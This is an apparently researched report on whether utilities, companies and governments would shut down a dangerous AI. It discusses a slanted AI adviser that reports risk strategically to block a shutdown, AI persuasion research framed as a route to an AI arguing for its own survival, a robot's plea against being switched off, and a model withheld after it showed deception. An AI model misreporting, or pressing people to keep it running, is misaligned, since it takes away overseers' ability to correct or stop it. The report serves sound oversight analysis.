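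The experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure that appears when they work together. A utility could guard against this fairly cheaply by using models from different developers, keeping their reports separate until all are finished, and showing managers any disagreement instead of a combined summary.

A slanted adviser could also adjust its report to cancel out a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that wants a person's final estimate to land on a target and can predict what another AI will tell them. Suppose a manager starts with a 10% estimate of the danger and weights that estimate and each adviser's report equally. The slanted adviser wants the manager to end up at 7%, just below the 7.5% that would justify a shutdown if reliance had raised the cost of shutting down to $600 million. If it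 is the only adviser, it reports 4%, because the average of 10 and 4 is 7. If it knows that an honest adviser will report 10%, it reports 1% instead, because the average of 10, 10 and 1 is also 7.

An adviser cannot report a risk below zero, which limits how far a slanted adviser could lower the manager's estimate. The table shows how far the estimate would fall if the adviser reported no risk at all.

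| Whom the manager consults | Lowest final estimate | Is a shutdown worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| The slanted adviser alone | 5% | No |
| The slanted adviser and one honest adviser | 6.7% | No |
| The slanted adviser and two honest advisers | 7.5% | Break-even |
| The slanted adviser and three honest advisers | 8% | Yes |
| The slanted adviser and three copies of it | 2% | No |

Equal weighting is a simplification, but in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment with 69 people, participants who saw advice from two AI systems kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgment. Real managers might also ignore an adviser whose report was far from all the others. An honest adviser can use the same technique to correct for a second opinion it knows is wrong, and in the experiment a simple version of it made people's forecasts more accurate on average. Whether or not the adviser is honest, the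 manager sees two advisers disagreeing sharply and needs evidence that neither supplied to find out which is right.

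## Could AI persuade the people in charge to leave it running?

An AI adviser can keep a system running by failing to mention a danger or by arguing against a shutdown. It might give a utility's chief executive dozens of reasons not to disconnect a data center and answer every objection. In written conversations with members of the public, AI is now more persuasive than debating champions and professional fundraisers.

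Pressure to leave an AI running could come from the AI itself, from people who use AI to argue their case, or from users' attachment to it, which may be unintended. These sources of pressure require different defenses. If the AI is arguing for itself, cutting its network connection ends the conversation. But that wouldn't stop a data-center owner's lobbyists from writing with another company's model, or customers who miss a chatbot from wanting it back.

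In the persuasion experiments described here, researchers told the AI what to argue, so the results show how persuasive AI can be when people direct it. A misaligned AI could use the same skills to argue for its own survival, but the experiments don't show whether any AI would try.

### Debating champions against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

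The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. In every group except the randomly chosen members of the public, the best persuader won £1,000, and the next three won £750, £500 and £250. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, practiced on real participants, and also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The canvassers, who ask strangers to support charities and other causes, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

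| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the policies a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
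| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. The coaching tool let the returning debaters read the instructions of the AI that had beaten them and practice against it. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

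The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Before this, the AI had sent messages of 294 words in under a second, while debaters had sent about 54 words after a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

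As a simple precaution, an executive could refuse to discuss a shutdown with an AI and accept only a one-page case, which staff would check claim by claim. That would remove much of the AI's advantage, but even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

AI models may not all persuade people by supplying more information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that instructions to rely on information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. Conversations that urged people to do something were more persuasive than others, but those that cited more sources and numbers were not.

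Chen and colleagues also compared AI with ordinary campaigning. They measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Talking to an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while watching a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. Some of the gap may come from the format, because the AI held a conversation in which it typically wrote 614 words. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between advertisements and chatbots, but less useful for judging whether AI could persuade a minister, who usually hears from people who can answer back.

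### How long it lasts, and whether people notice

Both experiments measured opinions immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. One conversation would therefore do little to sway a parliament that takes a year to pass a law, unless the AI kept repeating it. But officials might decide whether to cut the power ten minutes after the conversation, before the effect had faded. This is another argument for disconnecting a suspicious AI before debating whether to keep it running, since some of its influence could fade during the debate.

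Persuasion also works poorly when nobody has raised the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening in the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

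The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of secret persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a ballot on the policy, those effects would have meant swings of about 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The secret chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade. The topic never came up for 40% of its users, even though the researchers added features to encourage it, and users who discussed it more often were no more persuaded. The secret persuasion group as a whole also rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it.

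These results are reassuring about secret campaigns, which outside auditors could also detect by watching for changes in a chatbot's answers. They are less reassuring about a shutdown, because the head of a grid operator who asks an AI whether to cut off a data center has raised the subject herself. The open conversation is the better comparison for that case.

### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions matters little if they then act as they would have anyway. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the instructions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions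 changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

AI can raise money too. In the final experiment of the debating study, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children asked participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21. When participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. ChatGPT made no clear difference to donations in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, but nobody had told it to raise money.

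If utility managers behaved like the petition signers, AI would find it easier to get a manager who already dislikes a shutdown to object than to change the mind of one who wants it. Such an objection might be enough in a company where any senior manager can delay the decision.

But signing a petition requires people to act, while leaving an AI on mostly requires them to do nothing. In a closer parallel from the petition study, participants could switch a donation from the organization behind the petition to another charity, and those who had talked to the AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. Persuading someone to leave a donation in place is still very different from persuading a general to reverse a decision to disconnect a weapons system.

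### Ministers, grid chiefs and generals

None of these experiments tested people in the position of a minister deciding whether to order a shutdown. Participants gave their opinions alone, usually about policies they had no power over. A minister would have officials who disagree with one another, lawyers who tell her what she may order, and rivals waiting to blame her. She might also be personally responsible for deaths in hospitals that lost their software.

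Expertise might help her resist. In the debating study, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. The Dutch police officers in the earlier experiment also followed a computer's advice mainly when it matched their own judgment. But an official who knows a lot about electricity may know little about AI, and in an emergency she would have no time to check 37 claims. Being responsible for the decision could make her more careful, or it could make her more willing to accept any good reason to wait.

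She would also hear the other side. In the experiments, each participant talked to one persuader, and nobody argued for the opposite view. In a ministry, a security official could make the case for a shutdown, with help from another AI. If both sides had equally good help, their effects might partly cancel out.

The rules for making the decision may matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Among participants in the debating study who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Suppose five executives want to cut the power, and each talks separately with either an AI or a human who argues against it. Suppose also that the AI changes each executive's mind 48% of the time, and the human 30% of the time.

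| Who must still want the cut for it to go ahead | Chance that the AI prevents it | Chance that a human prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 3% | Less than 1% |
| A majority | 46% | 16% |
| All five | 96% | 83% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because real executives talk to each other and people may change their minds more readily about a policy than about a disaster. But if a company requires unanimity for a shutdown, even a human could easily talk it out of one. If any one executive can order a shutdown, one person's panic is enough to cause one, so that rule suits a brief and reversible measure, such as the hour of network isolation described earlier.

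The 48% is also a rough check on the failure rates assumed earlier for safeguards against a resisting AI. It is close to the lower rate (50%) and well below the higher one (80%). But persuasion accounts for only part of the assumed rates, because an AI could also hack or deceive its way past a safeguard.

### A robot that asked to stay on

People may hesitate to switch off a machine even if it gives them no real argument. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to, saying it was "scared that it will not brighten up again".

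Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. Only 1 of the other 42 did. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the plea waited an average of 10 seconds, compared with about 5 for those who had not. Of the 14 who left it on, 8 said they felt sorry for it and 6 said they did not want to act against its will.

The plea was scripted, and an experimenter controlled the robot from another room. Participants were free to leave the robot on, and doing so did no harm. People seem much less hesitant when someone in authority gives an order. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot the strongest available electric shock, though many felt uncomfortable, and another in which everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A technician with a clear order to open a breaker would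 therefore probably do it. Sympathy is more likely to matter earlier, when someone is still deciding whether to give the order.

The plea made participants who were enthusiastic about technology hesitate longer, but had little effect on those who weren't. *It was Tragic* (2025), a later study of a robot's shutdown, cites similar findings from 2024 that people with positive attitudes toward robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. If an organization puts enthusiasts in charge of its AI, they may be the people most reluctant to shut it down.

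### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a widely used AI model has already changed a company's decision to remove it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users and replaced it with the more advanced GPT-5. Protests began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Altman seemed a bit surprised by the reaction, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

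Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. Both samples came from searches for the protesters' own hashtag, so they represent committed supporters rather than typical users.

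OpenAI tried again six months later, giving two weeks' notice on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since given newer models a better personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and Small (2026) reported that one woman wept over the "death" of her AI husband. But OpenAI was also facing wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o, and this time it retired the model as planned.

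A model like GPT-4o can gain defenders because people find it warm and understanding, even if nobody designed it to defend itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models respond to vulnerable users, cites a researcher who regards this kind of attachment as a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's withdrawal.

The protests delayed the retirement by about half a year, but OpenAI was making a product decision, not responding to an emergency, and it had little to lose by restoring the model. It overcame much of the resistance by giving people time and a warmer replacement. A government that had to disconnect a dangerous AI within hours could offer neither. Protests that take days to build would probably come too late to prevent the shutdown, but they could force the authorities to reconnect the system before anyone knew it was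 safe.

The campaign has also outlasted the model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that a supporter proposed in October that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers could then run it, and OpenAI could no longer switch off every copy. Even a feature can become hard to withdraw. Users have started another petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), against OpenAI's plan to retire two older voice features on December 11. Its main argument is that customers depend on one of them for work, education and accessibility.

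### Changing who decides

OpenAI restored GPT-4o but still planned to retire it. Wu reports that at least one employee was openly hostile to the model, calling it "insufficiently aligned" and hoping it would die soon. The protesters got the model back for a while by making its withdrawal more damaging to OpenAI, whatever people there thought of it. Likewise, a minister could remain convinced that an AI is dangerous but leave it on because voters would punish her for taking it away. In the condition p × e × H > C, her estimate of the danger, p, stays the same while what she would lose by shutting it off, C, rises.

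Influence can also change who holds the office. Suppose a candidate who would disconnect a dangerous AI leads an election by 50.4% to 49.6%. Half the voters use the same chatbot, and it persuades one in a hundred of them to switch to her opponent. She then loses by 49.9% to 50.1%, though her own views haven't changed. The secret chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues produced an estimated swing of about that size, but the result could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions, but accept that small effects could matter in a close race. A company that tried this would also risk losing users once they noticed.

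Influencing appointments is an easier route, because fewer people have to agree. If an AI adviser convinced a utility's board that its head of security was an alarmist, the board could replace her with someone who already trusted the system. An experiment that tested both security chiefs might find that neither could be talked out of a shutdown they believed necessary, even though the second would believe one necessary less often.

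Rules can partly protect against this. Fixed terms make it harder to remove a regulator who wants to act, and a shutdown trigger written into law binds whoever holds the office. But if enough voters want the AI back, they can elect people who will repeal the trigger.

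## Would those who profit from AI cut it off?

Nvidia has a strong financial interest in keeping AI data centers on. They supplied about 93% of its $115.8 billion in revenue in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A company with that much revenue at stake could believe a warning about an AI system and still refuse to act on it.

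Commercial capture can affect officials as well as companies. Unlike a company's stake, an official's motives don't appear in any accounts, so researchers have often guessed at them from the results.

### How to recognize capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can forbid things, require things and hand out money, so companies have good reason to seek their favor. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth billions to a few firms while costing each customer a few dollars a year, so the firms hire lawyers and the customers hardly notice. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely identify it with the idea.

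A law letting officials disconnect dangerous data centers would have similarly lopsided effects. It could cost a few companies a fortune, while each resident would gain a slightly lower chance of a disaster that may never happen. Stigler's theory predicts that only the companies would attend the hearings.

Stigler also told researchers to work out what a policy was for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method. Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An industry may gain because officials made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit companies too. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

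- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

One famous piece of evidence that fails this test is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to become friendlier to railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss note, it shows what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission did.

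They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are more common. That is a sensible choice for historians, but for someone deciding which regulator should control an off switch, a missed case may do more harm than a false accusation. That person should not treat a lack of proof as evidence that a regulator is independent.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. A weakly captured regulator might disconnect an AI that was visibly wrecking hospitals, but ask for another week of evidence in a doubtful case. A strongly captured one might certify the system as safe and discourage anyone else from checking.

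### What a supplier would lose

Companies that sell to the AI industry might leave an AI running because refusing to sell would reduce their profits, even if they aren't captured in this sense. Suppose that one customer buys 15% of Nvidia's data-center products, and that Nvidia loses 70 cents of profit for each dollar of sales it gives up. Suppose also that its managers see a 10% chance of serious harm and an 80% chance that refusing to sell would prevent it. Only the quarter's revenue and the data-center share are real figures. The last column shows how large the harm would have to be, as Nvidia values it, to make refusing worthwhile.

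| Whom Nvidia refuses for one quarter | Lost revenue | Lost profit | Harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, while others buy 80% of its order | $3.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $28 billion |
| One customer, with no other buyers | $16.2 billion | $11.3 billion | $141 billion |
| Every data-center customer | $107.7 billion | $75.4 billion | $942 billion |

Refusing one customer costs Nvidia fairly little when others are waiting for the same chips. It could therefore refuse most easily during a shortage and least easily in a slump, when it would need every order. Refusing every customer would be expensive at any time. The 80% figure is also generous, because the customer could keep running its installed chips and buy new ones from Google or AMD.

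Data-center operators can act faster than chip makers, but many have bills to pay whether or not their servers are on. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together with Oracle, they have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes some items unrelated to AI, as well as leases of up to 30 years, on which an operator would still owe rent if it turned off its servers and lost the income from them.

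For the country as a whole, the stakes are much smaller. Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has raised US economic output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. The recession that began in late 2007 shrank the economy by about 4%. On these figures, the United States could stop building data centers without an economic disaster, although they don't cover the loss of AI that hospitals and banks already use. But the cost would fall heavily on a few companies, and Stigler expected an industry to get its way in that situation.

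### When lenders need the AI too

Debt can spread a company's losses to people who have never dealt with it. On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt after the US government declined to rescue it. Lenders could not tell who would fail next, so they stopped lending to one another. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had insured other firms against losses on mortgage debt. Within three weeks Congress had authorized $700 billion to stabilize the financial system. Many who hated bailing out banks voted for the money because they feared a collapse more.

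AI could become hard to stop in the same way. A company borrows to build a data center and repays the loan with rent from AI companies. If a government orders the building shut, the rent may stop and the owner may miss its loan payments. Pension funds and insurers that hold the debt then lose money, and other lenders, fearing more shutdowns, refuse to finance data centers. People with those pensions or insurance policies now have a reason to want the AI back on, even if they have never used a chatbot.

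The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank was concerned that AI profits might disappoint investors, but a shutdown could cause losses through the same channels.

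The financial damage from a shutdown depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a data center's owner owes $7 billion at 7% interest, or $490 million a year. If the owner loses a week's rent, it has to find about $9.4 million elsewhere to cover that week's interest, which is unpleasant but survivable. If lenders then expect more shutdowns and demand 8% when the loan is renewed, the owner pays an extra $70 million every year, far more than the week's shutdown cost. A government could calm lenders by saying in advance what would trigger a shutdown, how long it could last and who would pay.

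A dispute over OpenAI showed how unpopular government support for AI companies' debt would be. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the company's borrowing for computing, so taxpayers would cover some of the losses if it couldn't pay. She withdrew the remark that evening. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and he put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

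Sacks's argument works for an ordinary bankruptcy, since customers could move to a competitor. It works less well if a government has to shut down several companies' models at once because they share a dangerous flaw. Customers would then have no competitor to move to, and many borrowers would be in trouble at the same time.

A government could protect a data center's lenders without keeping the servers running. When the US government rescued AIG in 2008 to protect the financial system, it took a stake of nearly 80% and replaced the chief executive. It could similarly pay a data center's creditors and leave the AI off, though taxpayers would resent the bill and lenders who expected such help would take bigger risks.

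### Money in elections

The AI industry also spends money to help elect the officials who would make these decisions, though it entered the 2026 midterm campaign divided. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light national regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

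The money did not reliably win primaries. In Illinois in March, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won her congressional primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. Bean had served in Congress before and might have won anyway. Winning every race would still meet only part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because the fund would also have to change what the winners did in office. But spending can affect policy even if every candidate it supports loses, because legislators may avoid the subject for fear of becoming the next target.

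### PJM's plan to cut data centers first

The most direct test so far of whether officials will put other customers ahead of data centers came from the grid operator PJM. Power Magazine reports that PJM forecast peak demand would grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 of those coming from data centers. PJM doubted that enough new power plants would open in time.

In July 2026, PJM (2026) told federal regulators that large users without enough supply of their own might have to reduce their consumption before other customers did. The *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a public fact sheet, said this would free up power for other customers and lower the risk of household blackouts. According to the National Law Review, PJM wanted the arrangement to cover new large users from June 2027 and also wanted a mandatory registry of those users. Aton (2026)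 reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that large energy users in 13 states could have their power cut during shortages.

On October 9 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan, citing the states' jurisdiction and possible discrimination, as Howland reported. FERC kept two small parts and rejected the others mainly over jurisdiction, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). PJM will still change how it tracks very large new users, as Breslin (2026) reported in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

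Both grounds come from long-standing American electricity law. The federal commission regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, and the states regulate sales to final customers. Most data centers buy from a local utility, so a rule about which customers that utility must cut off comes close to what the states regulate. Federal law also forbids undue discrimination between customers. A plan like PJM's is open to that objection because it could treat a new data center worse than an identical one that opened a year earlier.

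Data-center companies gained from the ruling, and the industry had fought a similar idea before. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for abuses in its power markets, had filed a complaint asking that new data centers either bring their own power supply or accept curtailment. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reports that power-plant owners, utilities and data-center representatives protested. They argued that the monitor had not shown PJM was failing to meet reliability standards, and the commission denied the complaint for lack of proof. This is good evidence that the industry acted deliberately, at least in the earlier case.

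The evidence that this action changed the October decision is much weaker. Curtailment's effect on state powers was already one of the main points of dispute before PJM filed its plan, according to a newsletter from Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy business group. PJM had tried to avoid the dispute by having states write the rules for their own utilities, and for a while it dropped mandatory curtailment. The commission had also not been giving data centers everything they might want. In June it stopped short of what the Trump administration had sought on connecting them (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). In September it approved only part of PJM's plan to buy more power for data-center growth, because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026).

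The ruling may not have moved policy away from the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. By that measure, a commission that leaves retail customers to the states is doing its job, even if households fare worse in a shortage. The stated legal grounds are enough to explain the decision. Lobbying might have influenced how the commissioners read an unclear boundary, but nobody has shown that it did.

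Why the plan was blocked determines the remedy. If capture had blocked it, a new law would probably face the same resistance, whereas the states can act if the obstacle was jurisdiction. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) says the ruling leaves the issue largely to them. In November, PJM proposed studying requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That would change how data centers join the grid, but wouldn't help anyone cut them off.

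### Chip exports

Nvidia's campaign against export limits comes closer to meeting the strict test. In January 2025 it publicly attacked a Biden administration rule that would have capped many countries' purchases of advanced chips. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. In April, however, it had begun requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government said it would grant the licenses. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 25% of the money.

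The industry clearly acted, and policy clearly shifted, but it is harder to say whether the shift went against the public interest. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents argue that the sales strengthen a military rival. The government also had its own reasons to relent, because it was negotiating with China over trade. Lobbying probably contributed to the shift, but how much is uncertain.

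The 25% payment could matter for longer than the lobbying. A government that receives a share of each sale loses income when it blocks one, so it has a financial reason to allow sales whatever its officials think of Nvidia, and even if no company tries to influence them.

The US government has restricted the use of Nvidia's chips even though this threatens sales that Nvidia would presumably like to keep. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese AI developers had been renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries. One of them, Moonshot, expects the wait between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according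 to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

So a government can use its control over chips even when its most valuable company stands to lose. But these rules hold back a competitor's AI. They don't take software away from American hospitals, banks or voters, and they let politicians look tough on China. Restricting AI that the country itself relies on would be much harder.

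### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI acted on its own test results, without an order from a regulator, while competing with Anthropic and Google.

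This counts against the idea that companies will always put sales before safety. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But the decision was unusually easy. No customer had GPT-6.1 Astra, so none relied on it. OpenAI could keep selling its older models, and it lost only a few weeks because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, and companies often delay bad products for purely commercial reasons.

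An AI company can also withhold a model from customers without turning it off, and go on using it for its own research, where it may be most valuable. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that employees at both companies have been debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. No outside users would protest if such a model were shut down, but its owner would have a strong reason to keep it running, and few outsiders would know that it was dangerous.

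### Who would gain from a shutdown

Commercial interest can also favor cutting an AI off. The simplest way to create that interest is to make leverage holders pay for harm they could have prevented. In the earlier utility example, reliance had raised the cost of a shutdown to $600 million, and the managers counted only $4 billion of the $10 billion of possible damage, so they left the power on. If courts would make the company pay for damage it had ignored after a clear warning, the managers would have to count more of that damage. They would cut the power once the damage they counted passed $7.5 billion, so liability for a little over half of the neglected $6 billion would be enough.

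The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent harm large enough to bankrupt a company many times over, because the company can't pay more than it owns. The customer can also sue if the utility disconnects it and the danger turns out to be imaginary. A law would therefore have to protect managers who cut the power in good faith, or the risk of being sued for disconnecting a customer could offset the risk of being sued for failing to.

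A company's competitors would welcome a shutdown of its AI too. They could pick up its customers within days, and a cloud company that sells several models could offer a replacement the same day. Competitors also have the skill to spot a dangerous system and a motive to report it, but officials would have to treat their warnings with suspicion because they stand to gain. The incentive is weaker where one competitor owns part of another, as with Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic while developing their own models. There is no such incentive if the shutdown order covers every leading model.

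Other electricity customers have the most straightforward interest in cutting off AI, because they want the same power. A factory or household in PJM's region might prefer that data centers lose power first even if it doesn't believe AI is dangerous. Some communities have refused to have data centers at all. A utility also loses less by disconnecting a data center on a hot afternoon when power is short, because it can use the electricity to supply other paying customers, just as Nvidia can resell a refused customer's chips. On a mild April night with power to spare, the utility would have no other buyer for that electricity.

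## What has happened when institutions ordered out something they relied on?

In February 2026, just before a war with Iran, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which the US military depended on. Parts of the military kept using it for months. Palantir, the contractor that had hosted Claude on secure networks, said they had stopped by mid-October. This is the closest real test so far of whether people will give up an AI system they rely on. The model OpenAI held back in September 2026 was a weaker test because nobody outside the company depended on it.

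### The dispute over Claude's limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. DefenseScoop reporter Vincent (2026) writes that it was the first leading AI model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

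The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict what the military may lawfully do, and that such limits could put troops at risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He said the limits covered broad kinds of use and gave Anthropic no say over particular operations (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

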